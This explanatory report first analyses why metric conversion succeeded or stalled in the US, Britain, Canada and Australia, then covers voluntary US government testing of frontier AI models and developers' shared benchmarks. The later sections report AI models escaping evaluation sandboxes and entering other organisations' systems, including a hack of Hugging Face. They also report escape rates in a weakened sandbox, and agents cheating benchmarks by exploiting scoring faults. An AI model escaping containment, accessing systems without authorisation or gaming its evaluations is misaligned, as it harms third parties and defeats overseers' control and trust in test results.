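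An agreed date costs far less, provided that the firms believe in it. Farrell and Saloner showed in a 1985 article that a group does not get stuck if its members have identical interests and all know it. In the example, the first firm could work out that each of the others, up to the tenth, would find it worthwhile to follow, so it would expect to finish with 30 and would convert. Firms can get stuck when they are unsure of one another. A firm may know that metric units are worth 15 to itself but suspect that they are worth nothing to its partners, so it sensibly waits. In a later survey, Farrell and Klemperer list "wait-and-see" among the ways coordination breaks down.

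If metric units bring only 10 extra, excess momentum appears, meaning that firms convert even though the change leaves the group worse off. Ten converted firms would have 25 each, 2 less than they started with. But once five firms have converted, each of the others gets 13 by converting and 12 by staying, so the rest would follow. GAO had the same worry about American firms that were converting because they thought everyone would.

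Suppose metric units bring no extra gain and going back to customary units also costs 12. A converted firm with *m* others still on metric units gets 3*m* by staying and 3(9 − *m*) − 12 by going back. With three others left, that is 9 against 6, so it stays. With two left, it is 6 against 9, so it goes back. A firm that has not converted, however, would not do so by choice until seven others had. When three to six others use metric units, a firm keeps whatever system it has. If metric units do bring the extra 15, a converted firm has no reason to go back even when all the others have.

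### How the American cases fit

| Sector | Gain that did not depend on other firms | What brought the others along | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and earthmoving machines | One design for plants at home and abroad | Orders from the largest buyers | Converted, apart from some parts and displays |
| Wine and spirits | Fewer bottle types, and a chance to raise prices | A legal deadline that producers had asked for | Converted completely |
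| Soft drinks | New bottles that sold well | Nothing, and little was needed | Converted in part |
| Gasoline | Cheaper changes to old pumps, for a few years | Nothing | Hundreds of stations tried litres, without lasting success |
| Highway construction | Very little | Federal grants, until 1998 | Most states converted, and all went back |

GM corresponds to the large buyer in the example. Its foreign plants gave it a reason to start, and thousands of suppliers depended on its business. A cost of 12 would overstate the cost to those suppliers, since most of them kept their inch machines and converted only the numbers on the drawings.

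A state highway department worked with its contractors, its counties and neighbouring states. Most of the contractors' other customers never converted, so a department could obey the federal rule for years and still have too few metric partners to make staying metric worthwhile. Once states were free to return to customary units, each one that did also left the remaining states with one fewer metric partner.

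The ten firms all trade with one another, but real sectors are often more separate. If the ten are split into two groups of five that never deal with each other, a firm will convert once just two others in its group have. One group can then stay metric and the other customary indefinitely, at no cost to either. This helps explain why distillers, whose bottles did not have to fit any other industry's products, could change without waiting for the rest of the country. Carver, who ran the metric programme at NIST, thought in *A Metric for Success* (1994) that American industry and the public might have settled into a similar "stable condition" of accepting two systems, which he wanted to end.

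Gasoline fits the example less well. In the example, a lone converter loses because nobody else uses its standard. A station that priced by the litre lost customers because drivers could not easily compare its price with the gallon price across the street, so its rivals stood to gain by keeping gallon prices.

Nobody has measured these gains and costs for any of the sectors, and with freely chosen numbers the example could fit almost any history. It is more useful as a warning that a sector may stay on customary units even if all its members would be better off converting, or convert even if they would not be better off. Whether a sector converted is therefore not good evidence of whether metric units were worth having.

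### Good standards in inches

The historian Stephen Mihm (2022) argues in *Inching toward Modernity* that the attacks on the metric system in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries came from progressive engineers and industrialists, the same people who had set the country's first industrial standards. Writers often blame America's customary units on conservative resistance to a modern idea instead. The opponents Mihm describes were leaders in machine tools, railways and metalworking, and many of them helped develop what became known as scientific management. One of them, Coleman Sellers, asked fellow mechanical engineers in 1880 whether it was wise to bring the metric system into their machine shops. Another, Frederick Halsey, published *The Metric Fallacy* in 1904.

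Mihm also describes a case in which the less standardised side was interested in metric units. In 1889 the New England Railroad Club, which represented some of the smaller railways of the Northeast, asked for a discussion of the metric system. The club had a history of opposing the standard component sizes that competitors elsewhere preferred. Mihm adds that the metric movement was unusually strong in the region, so rivalry may not have been the only reason.

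For the ten firms, a good inch standard that every shop already uses makes metric units less valuable and raises the cost of changing. This persuasively explains why the United States still had so much to convert in 1975, but it explains less well who resisted then, since the episodes Mihm documents run mostly from the 1870s to the 1920s. In the 1970s some of the largest engineering companies led the conversion, and GAO found most of the opposition among small businesses and the general public.

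GAO doubted that the benefits exceeded the costs. Its survey had found little sign that units of measurement held back trade, and federal trade officials told it that nobody had defined measurement as a trade barrier. If GAO was right, the extra gain was below 12 for most sectors, and not converting was a sound decision that inertia is not needed to explain. Firms gave similar reasons in the 1990s. Carver reports that some respondents to a Commerce Department survey could not justify the investment because the benefits were not immediate, while companies that did not export saw no need to change.

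Carver replied that such firms judged their own position correctly but missed the benefit to the country, and that ordinary accounting hid the continuing cost of using inches. He put no figure on either, but the hidden cost is real. GAO heard of an aluminium plant where an operator set a furnace using a Celsius gauge that he thought was in Fahrenheit, and covered the inside of the furnace with molten metal. GAO listed this as a hazard of converting, but it is equally a hazard of leaving a conversion half finished.

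GAO's doubts largely explain the reluctance of brewers and dairies, which saw nothing to gain, but not that of small gasoline dealers, who did not want to be the first to switch even though adapting their old pumps to litres would have cost about half as much as staying with gallons.

### Compulsion in Britain

The simplest explanation is that nobody made Americans convert. One lesson GAO drew from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain was that a successful voluntary conversion must eventually become mandatory. Britain is the best test, because its government tried both voluntary and mandatory conversion on different goods.

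In 1965 the Federation of British Industries told the British government that a large majority of its members wanted to convert. More than half of British exports already went to metric countries, and the government hoped that most of industry would finish by 1975. The change was voluntary, but the Department of Trade and Industry wrote in a 1972 policy paper that it could not be "a haphazard affair, left to individual whim and decision".

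Voluntary decisions produced the vast majority of Britain's metric changes, according to the final report of its Metrication Board (1980). These changes covered construction, industrial materials, much of manufacturing and the wholesale trade in petrol, milk and cheese. Engineering fell well short of its target of 75 per cent metric production by the end of 1975. Industry leaders said their pace depended heavily on other sectors, above all retailing, which is the kind of dependence the ten-firm example describes.

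Shops were the main difficulty. Carpet and fabric retailers agreed to sell by the square metre and began in February 1975. Humble, the Metrication Board's last director, recalls in the memoir *Historical perspectives* that one large chain went back to the square yard in 1977. A carpet at £10 a square yard costs almost the same as one at £12 a square metre, because a square metre is about a fifth larger, but shoppers did not believe it. They bought the carpet that looked cheaper, and the agreement collapsed.

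The carpet chain went back while many competitors were still selling by the metre, and it gained from being different from them. A date that everyone trusts is enough when firms merely dislike going first, and once all have moved, none wants to leave. But if a firm can win customers by going back, someone needs to enforce the date. Food shops had the same temptation, since the price of a pound looks lower than the price of 500 grams, which is about a tenth more.

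In 1979 Britain's Metrication Board consulted about a hundred organisations in the retail trade and its suppliers, and none would recommend a voluntary change in the near future. But every part of the retail trade, though unenthusiastic about metric units, was willing to accept an early timetable if Parliament made it law.

In 1976 the British Parliament allowed legal cut-off dates, and ministers applied them to packaged foods such as sugar, salt, bread, tea and butter, on timetables agreed with each trade. By the start of 1980 more than 95 per cent of basic packaged foods, by value, came in round metric sizes. The Metrication Board asked manufacturers to assure it that the new packs would cost no more, weight for weight. The most common new jar of instant coffee held nearly 12 per cent less than the old one, and the major makers promised to cut their prices to shops by at least 10 per cent.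 American distillers, by contrast, had raised the unit price of their smallest bottles as they shrank them. In August 1979, when coffee, butter and margarine were all changing, the Board and nine local authorities received 19,500 enquiries, of which 38 were complaints about metrication.

Ministers laid similar orders for loose goods before Parliament in March 1978 and withdrew them in May. The reason given in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, was apprehension about legal sanctions against retailers. According to the *Retailing* page of the UK Metric Association, a campaign group, metric labelling of packaged goods became compulsory between 1975 and 1995, and metric weighing and pricing of loose goods became compulsory in 2000. Road distances, speed limits and draught beer are still in imperial units, the British counterpart of US customary units.

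Some British consumer goods converted to metric sizes without a cut-off date. Ministers permitted but did not require metric sizes for instant coffee and packaged potatoes, and the coffee makers changed while most of the potato packers did not. The main tobacco manufacturers voluntarily moved all their pipe and rolling tobacco to metric packs by June 1979. Coffee and tobacco each had a few large producers, which could be fairly sure what the others would do.

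British petrol stations had the same trouble with old pumps as American ones, but according to the UK Metric Association they have sold petrol by the litre since the early 1980s. Many British stations had been posting half the real price because their pumps could not show the full price of a gallon, and changing a pump to litres generally cost less than enabling it to show prices above £2 a gallon. The two main trade bodies recommended that all stations sell by the litre by the end of 1982, and the major oil companies agreed to change over in a common period, whereas the American companies had feared that fixing a date together would break antitrust law. British drivers had also been buying packaged food in grams, so litres were probably less strange to them.

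### Compulsion in Canada and Australia

Canada used the law earlier in the process. It changed its road signs in 1977 and required stations to sell gasoline by the litre from 1981. It also departed from the principle that costs should lie where they fall. GAO found that the government helped certain workers pay for metric tools, which lowered the cost of switching for people who had little to gain from it. Food shops and building sites converted only partly. Supermarkets still advertise meat and vegetables by the pound, and builders still buy timber in inches, as do the American customers of Canadian sawmills.

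Australia went furthest, setting up a conversion board in 1970, changing its road signs in July 1974, and withdrawing imperial units from general legal use by 1988. Its pilots still measure altitude in feet, as pilots do in most of the world. The UK Metric Association (2005) believes that the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, the public broadcaster, helped a great deal by giving only metric values. That is plausible, since listeners who hear both units have little reason to learn the new one, but it is a campaign group's opinion, unsupported by measurement.

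Compulsion explains a good deal about shops, where Canada, Australia and Britain all relied on it. It also fits what happened on roads, since the Canadian and Australian governments changed their signs and the British government kept its own in miles. It explains less about factories, because American carmakers and much of British industry converted without it. American states converted under a federal condition but did not remain metric, because the condition covered their transportation departments and not most of the departments' partners.

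### Politics and the home market

Britain, the United States and Canada all closed their metric bodies between 1980 and 1985. In November 1979 Sally Oppenheim, the British minister for consumer affairs, told Parliament that there was "very limited scope" left for the Metrication Board (Hansard 1979), and the Board closed the following year. President Reagan's administration closed the American board in 1982, and Canada's new Conservative government abolished the Metric Commission in 1985.

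Much of the damage to metrication came before the political reaction that might seem to have caused it. The American plan for metric road signs collapsed in 1977. Roy Hattersley, the British minister who withdrew the orders on loose goods in 1978, belonged to the Labour government that had supported metrication. Humble reports speculation that Hattersley feared losing votes at the coming election and expected to bring the orders back after winning it, but Labour lost. Humble had spent years on the programme and was bitter about its end, so his account of the minister's motives deserves caution, though the withdrawal itself is on record.

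The political reaction against metric conversion did more to stop unfinished conversions than to undo finished ones. British sugar and Canadian gasoline stayed metric under governments that disliked compulsory conversion, and American carmakers completed most of their conversion under President Reagan, who closed the Metric Board. This fits the ten-firm example, in which a firm whose partners have all converted would be the only one going back.

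No country with nearly as large an economy and population had ever converted, which GAO gave as another reason to expect the United States to be different. In the example, a firm with five of its nine partners abroad and already metric converts at once, without waiting for anyone at home. American steelmakers, which sold nearly everything in North America, had almost no such partners. The size of the home market helps explain why Britain's exporters asked for metric units and why the American companies that led the change were multinationals.

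Foreign trade does not explain why Canada converted, since its biggest customer by far was the United States. The Canadian government expected the United States to convert as well, and carried on when that did not happen. Trade also doesn't explain much about British shops, which sold to people who lived nearby. Trade could start a conversion in factories, but governments had to decide whether to finish it in shops.

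The four countries GAO studied differed from the United States in too many ways to isolate one cause. Britain joined the European Economic Community in 1973 and became legally bound to use metric units. A British or Canadian government with a parliamentary majority could usually pass the orders it wanted, while American counties owned most of the road signs. All four governments had also committed themselves to converting, so GAO could not learn how any of these countries would have fared without that commitment. GAO had the four countries' metric bodies review its account but did not check their answers.

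### Where voluntary conversion lasted

Across these cases, conversions that firms chose for themselves tended to last under four conditions:

- The firm had a gain of its own that continued after the change. Multinationals kept saving on drawings for their foreign plants, whereas the saving from litre pumps disappeared as stations bought new ones.
- One large buyer, or a few producers, could move most of the firms whose products had to fit together or whose prices customers compared.
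- No competitor could win customers by keeping the old unit or returning to it. Where one could, as with carpets, the trade itself asked for a legal deadline.
- Firms could convert when they were replacing equipment, designs or packaging anyway.

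## Voluntary government testing of AI models in the United States

No federal law requires an American company to let the government test an AI model before releasing it. Several of the largest developers do so voluntarily, under agreements with an office in the Department of Commerce that has had three names since 2023. In 2026 the government also set up a voluntary, classified test of hacking ability, and six companies made a voluntary promise to let outside evaluators check their safety controls.

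### From safety institute to point of contact

The office began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which NIST set up to evaluate the most capable models and develop technical standards for testing them. According to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025), a wiki article with an automated summary, the institute started in 2023 with $10 million and a consortium of more than 280 members, including the major AI companies. It had no authority to regulate these companies.

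In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, turned the Institute into CAISI. The office stayed inside NIST, and the plan was to make it industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research (NIST, 2025). ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* lists among its new duties guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Lutnick had told an awards ceremony in May that customers wanted somewhere to ask whether anyone had checked a model, and that "we're not going to regulate it."

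The office got its third name from an order that President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the office became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that the new term covers AI in general, so the change did not limit the office to some future class of machines.

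NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the office's current duties. The office makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, compares American systems with foreign ones, and helps industry write voluntary standards. Like the Metric Board, it cannot compel anyone. But it does the testing itself, so a developer that takes part gets results.

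### The testing agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, giving the Institute access to their major new models before and after release. The Institute and its British counterpart then tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in what EA Crux Project calls the first joint evaluation by the two governments.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

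A developer typically hands over a model before its public release, often with its safeguards weakened or removed. Safeguards make a model refuse dangerous requests, and evaluators cannot tell from a refusal whether the model could have carried out the request. Specialists from other agencies may join the tests and comment on them through a task force that CAISI runs, and some of the work can take place in classified facilities. The government learns what the model can do, and the developer can use the findings to improve it.

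NIST's announcement mentions no pass mark, no power to delay a release, and no penalty for a company that withholds a model or leaves the programme. The agreements leave room to adapt as the technology changes, which is sensible because the tests may be out of date within months. That flexibility also makes the agreements easy for a new administration to rewrite, as the 2024 signatories have already found.

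Because one office tests models from five rival developers, it could give them all the same tasks under the same test setup. The scores would then be much easier to compare than the developers' own, each of which may come from a different setup. NIST has not said whether CAISI works this way. Even if it does, a score from a model without safeguards would not describe the product that customers buy.

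### What the centre publishes

CAISI publishes much more about its methods, and about Chinese models, than about the American models it tests before release. Four of the CAISI announcements listed by NIST concern models from two Chinese companies. CAISI evaluated several of DeepSeek's models in 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, then Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 that summer. Two more announcements concern joint work with the British institute, including a test before release. These are few public reports compared with the 40 or more evaluations that CAISI had completed by May.

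The difference arises because both of Z.ai's models are open-weight, so anyone could test them without permission, whereas American developers share unreleased products in confidence. A detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could also be dangerous in itself. As a result, an outside researcher can learn how the centre rated a Chinese competitor's models, but usually not whether the centre's tests led an American developer to change anything.

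The methods papers are more useful to other evaluators. They include the statistical paper that used 22 frontier models, a review of the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after release, and practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. Incident handling has become urgent. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from an evaluation environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the environment meant to contain them.

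### The draft guidance on benchmarks

CAISI's draft of January 2026 is the closest thing the United States has to an official evaluation standard. It covers automated benchmarks, in which software runs the tasks and scores the answers, and it divides the evaluator's work into three stages. First, the evaluator sets the goal of the test and chooses a relevant benchmark. Next, the evaluator designs the procedure, writes the code, runs the tasks and checks for errors. Finally, the evaluator estimates the uncertainty in the results, publishes enough detail for others to judge them, and claims no more than the test supports.

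Suppose an evaluator uses 40 hacking puzzles from student competitions to test whether a model could help someone break into a company's network. Each puzzle has a known solution and nobody defending it, so a good score is evidence that the model can solve such puzzles, but only weak evidence that it could help break into a real network. If the model solves 20 of the 40, and the puzzles are a fair sample of a larger class, its true success rate on that class could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 65 per cent. If a second model solves 24, the evaluator would still have no good grounds for calling it better at hacking.

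The practices would make the reporting of individual results more honest. They would do less to make results comparable across developers, because CAISI did not choose a benchmark or prescribe a test setup, but readers could at least see why two scores differed.

CAISI asked for public comments on the draft, and NIST has announced several newer documents but no final version of this one. The newest is a draft on measuring "uplift", the difference between what people can do with a model's help and what they can do without it. Measuring uplift usually requires volunteers and a comparison group, so an automated benchmark is usually not enough. Comments on that draft are open until 22 February 2027.

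### The June order and the August framework

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asked developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) describes the order as a retreat from an earlier draft with a much longer review period, after months of infighting within the administration.

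The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how the testing works. A small group of national security officials develops a classified process for benchmarking models' advanced hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models reach the classified threshold and count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks participating developers to give it access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". These partners, mainly companies that run critical infrastructure, get the models before the public. Early access presumably gives a power company, for example, time to fix weaknesses that an attacker could find with the same model.

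An executive order has no signatories among the developers, who decide separately whether to take part. One that refuses can still release its model.

In July the government was also negotiating voluntary standards for releasing new models. According to Stan, these would set benchmarks and timelines and determine who could use a model at home and abroad. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework for testing hacking ability that the June order called for. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, according to an official, the White House had met the deadline and talks about the next steps were under way. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House did not release the document, its measures or the date companies would start using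 it.

Keeping such a test secret has some advantages. Unpublished questions cannot end up in a model's training data, and a public list of hacking tasks might help attackers. If the agencies give every model the same classified test, they can also compare results across developers. But nobody outside the process can confirm that every model gets the same test, and a developer that disagrees with its result may not be able to see the test.

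The Federation objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake, and that the government has published no criteria for trusted partners. It proposes that the Defense Department use federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. A federal programme already checks the security of cloud services in roughly this way. The Federation also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners.

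These centres have secure buildings and experienced staff, and the Federation stresses that they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. But they depend on contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could catch technical errors, but they might find it harder to tell their sponsor that its threshold was wrong.

It is also unclear who will run the testing. NIST describes the centre as the leader of unclassified evaluations, while the order assigns the classified benchmark to national security officials. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing *The Information*, adds that around April Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the centre. By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's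 senior staff to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move may speed up decisions, but it would bring the people who evaluate the models closer to the people who decide AI policy.

### The Joint Commitment

The companies made their most public promise on 29 September 2026, when Trump and six technology executives signed a two-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which the White House also called its Accord on Super Intelligence. Jensen Huang signed for the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. Their companies differ slightly from the group with testing agreements.

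| Company | Testing agreement announced by May 2026 | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, since 2024 | Signed |
| OpenAI | Yes, since 2024 | Signed |
| Google | Yes, through Google DeepMind | Signed |
| xAI | Yes | Signed |
| Microsoft | Yes | Not among the signatories |
| Meta | None | Signed |
| Nvidia | None | Signed |

Each company promised four layers of "controls and audits", according to the signed text as reported in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The first is internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. These controls must cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and keep models from entering other systems in unintended ways. The second is an internal team that makes sure the controls work, and the third is an independent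 outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

Under the commitment on outside testing, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so companies with strict controls and companies with lax ones could both pass. The commitment does not specify a benchmark, test setup or reporting format for the outside evaluators to share, and it gives the government's testing centre no role in their work.

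The agreement could still lead to common methods, because the companies agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards and best practices. Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start". The signatories also wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the steps into law, and that they would carry them out whether or not anyone required it.

Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirement. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement. When asked about misuse of the models, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could act. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which has penalised companies for breaking public promises to consumers and would be the obvious agency to act if a signatory quietly dropped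 its audits.

A company that breaks its promise may still face consequences under other laws. OpenAI faces a class action over an incident in which its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The plaintiffs rely on a California computer fraud law that is much older than the commitment. State laws on testing and reporting also impose duties. But a court hearing a claim about a hack would decide whether someone caused harm, not whether the company's evaluations were any good.

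### Access and evidence

A few days before the signing, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asked how to ensure that outside evaluations produce useful results, a problem for all of these arrangements. Several leading companies had by then committed to letting outside evaluators into their operations.

An evaluator with full access still has to choose a test that measures something people care about. Suppose two auditors test different companies, each planting ten attempts to escape from a test environment, and each company's monitors catch nine. If the first auditor planted crude attempts and the second planted subtle ones, the second company has much better monitors, but nobody could tell this from the scores. The auditors would need to agree on the attempts beforehand, or at least publish them.

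A model can also spoil a test by cheating. The centre's research blog has an article on this problem in evaluations of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. An agent might find the answer online or exploit a fault in the scoring program, and the evaluator would then record an ability that the agent had not used. Evaluators have to read the record of what the agent did to detect this, so access to the model alone is not enough.

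A company may also fail to act on useful evidence. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face incident. If the report is accurate, people with access had already warned the company. The commitment's internal team and board committee address this problem more directly than another evaluator would, provided that the directors hear the warnings and act on them.

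Inconsistent methods are less of a problem for the government's tests, because the centre can repeat a test on several companies' models, but secrecy is more of a problem. A result that only officials and the developer see may be good evidence for them, but customers cannot use it to choose between products, and other laboratories cannot check it for errors.

### The case for staying voluntary

The administration's main argument is that the government learns more by working with the companies than by regulating them. The vice president made this case at the signing, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The testing record gives this argument some support. CAISI completed more than 40 evaluations without the power to demand models. Companies often gave it versions without safeguards, which a firm expecting a fine might be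 slower to hand over. Agreements are also quicker to change than laws. House Speaker Mike Johnson said advances in technology had already made a congressional AI task force's recommendations "obsolete".

Trump added that the models were too complex for an outsider to examine, and praised the companies for policing themselves. This argument weakens the case for the agreement he had just signed, which relies on outside auditors to examine the controls around those models. It is also hard to reconcile with the testing agreements, under which government evaluators had been examining the models for two years.

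Huang said that innovation and safety did not conflict. If so, a developer should gain from good testing whatever its rivals do, and a rule would add little. But Amodei, who signed the same document, said that the risks were real and that how to deal with them was still under discussion. He had also been the most prominent advocate of slowing the development of frontier models, which a company would find hard to do alone if its rivals kept going.

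In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the commitment in many ways a positive step towards a standard of self-regulation, but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejects the approach altogether. He told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions.

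The success of the testing agreements does not settle this disagreement. Companies joined when testing placed little burden on them and could not stop a release. It is unclear whether they would keep taking part if a bad result delayed a valuable product. Most results are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether any company has already faced this situation.

The government could use its own purchases to make testing matter more without a general law. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration to support evaluations when agencies obtain AI through USAi, a federal platform for AI tools. NIST's announcement of the agreement mentions no minimum score for models. Requiring one would make testing a condition of sale and give developers that want federal customers a reason to accept the same test.

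## Benchmarks and reporting formats shared by competing developers

The government's testing centre could give rival models the same test, but it publishes little about the American models it examines. Everyone else has to rely mainly on what developers publish when they release a model. Developers usually publish an announcement with a table of benchmark scores, along with a system card, a much longer report on what the model can do and how safely it behaves. Competing developers now report results from a fair number of the same capability tests but hardly any of the same safety tests.

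### Counting the shared tests

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model, with Fable having strong safeguards against misuse and Mythos available only to approved organisations. The launch table compared them with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on fourteen benchmarks. In *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, Vonk (2026) counted seven rows with a blank for one or both rivals. Anthropic scored one benchmark in two ways, so seven or eight rows have figures for all three companies.

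Anthropic chose which tests to include in its November table, and a rival would have chosen others. Eight days later OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) lists six tests from that announcement. One of them, FrontierCode 2.0, is also in Anthropic's November table. It measures whether a model's changes to open-source software are good enough for the maintainers to accept. Another, Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, was in the table Anthropic published with its previous model in September.

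The overlap is larger over the whole of 2026, with Anthropic and OpenAI both reporting scores on at least nine of the same tests. R&D World (2026) collected the first five rows below from the companies' own documents. The rest come from *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026), from OpenAI, and from the blogs of Vellum, Atlas Cloud and CodingFleet, which sell AI services.

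| Test | What the model does | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Repairs software | Mythos 5, 80.3% | GPT-5.5, 58.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Answers academic questions | Mythos 5, 59.0% | GPT-5.5, 41.4% |
| BrowseComp | Finds obscure facts online | Mythos 5, 88.0% | GPT-5.5, 84.4% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operates a desktop computer | Mythos 5, 85.0% | GPT-5.5, 78.7% |
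| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Works from a command line | Mythos 5, 88.0% | GPT-5.5, 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Carries out scientific investigations | Fable 5.1, 52.6% | GPT-6 Astra, 64.6% |
| AutomationBench | Runs business workflows | Fable 5.2, 51.4% | GPT-6 Astra, 41.4% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes open-source software | Fable 5.2, 49.1% | GPT-6 Astra, 42.8% |
| ExploitBench | Turns known software flaws into attacks | Mythos 5, 78.0% | GPT-6 Astra, 100% |

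Google shares some of these benchmarks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, the model card for a smaller mid-year model, includes Humanity's Last Exam, and Anthropic's November table has figures for Gemini 4 Carbon on FrontierCode and AutomationBench. Adding xAI or a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek to the comparison could only reduce the number of tests that every company reports.

Developers can report scores under the same benchmark name without running the same test. Franzen reports that, according to Anthropic's system card, the companies used different tasks for CyScenarioBench, a hacking test, so the scores are only loosely comparable. Benchmark versions also change quickly. OpenAI had moved to Terminal-Bench 4.0 and OSWorld 2.0 by September, and it reports results for the third version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, while Google's card lists results for the second.

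It is also not always clear who ran the tests. Vonk describes every row of Anthropic's table as the company's own measurement, but the note about CyScenarioBench implies that OpenAI ran that test itself. On RoboDojo, which tests control of a simulated two-armed robot, Anthropic ran rival models in the same test setup as its own, according to the announcement as quoted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The shared setup makes the scores easier to compare, but Anthropic was both running the comparison and competing in it.

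Several of the shared tests belong to outside firms. The coding company Cognition runs FrontierCode, and Vals AI, an independent tester, publishes one of the science tests in OpenAI's announcement. Carmakers had to meet and agree before they could share standards for stamping equipment, but AI developers can end up with the same benchmark without consulting one another because each chooses from publicly available tests. Each developer can also drop a benchmark at its next release.

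### Safety results

The announcements from Anthropic and OpenAI both have a section called "Safety and alignment", but the results are hard to compare. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) compares Fable's coding and robotics scores with OpenAI's, but it compares the safety results of Anthropic's new models only with those of its old ones. In one test, Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them from reaching other systems. Mythos 5.2 tried to escape in about 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

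This is useful evidence that Anthropic's models improved on Anthropic's test, but it does not show whether OpenAI's models escape more or less often, since a different company would weaken its sandbox differently. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card, covers many other safety tests, including tests of whether the model would help with influence campaigns or obey hidden instructions in the material it reads. The card also contains a report on the model's capabilities by METR, an outside evaluator. Comparing companies would require each of them to publish the same tests, and judging by the launch coverage, they share no tests of how models behave.

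Hacking tests are harder to classify. A high score on ExploitBench is a safety warning, but the developer also has a commercial reason to publish it, because security firms want to buy models that find flaws well. OpenAI reported a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra with the product's safeguards removed, compared with 78.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It then built a new version of the test from flaws dating from June to August 2026, because the model might have seen the older ones in training. High scores in cybersecurity and biology, the two safety-related subjects in Anthropic's launch table, are likewise both a warning and a selling point. Anthropic filled those rows with results from Mythos, which ordinary customers cannot use.

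### Tests that outsiders run

Some outside testers score every major model, even if its developer doesn't report results on their tests. Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives that model 65 points, the highest of 74 models. The firm also scored GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon when they came out, and gave 20 points to a small open-weight model from the start-up Thinking Machines. Vals AI has its own tests of legal, financial and other professional work. In its *Claude Fable 5.1*, some of these tests rank more than a hundred models and one ranks only seven. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, tests new models on them in a standard setup.

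The Intelligence Index comes closest to a common standard for capability, because one organisation gives many models the same tasks. It is also expensive to run. Fable 5.2 produced 275 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, while completing it. At Anthropic's price of $40 per million tokens, that output alone would cost $11,000 for one model at one setting.

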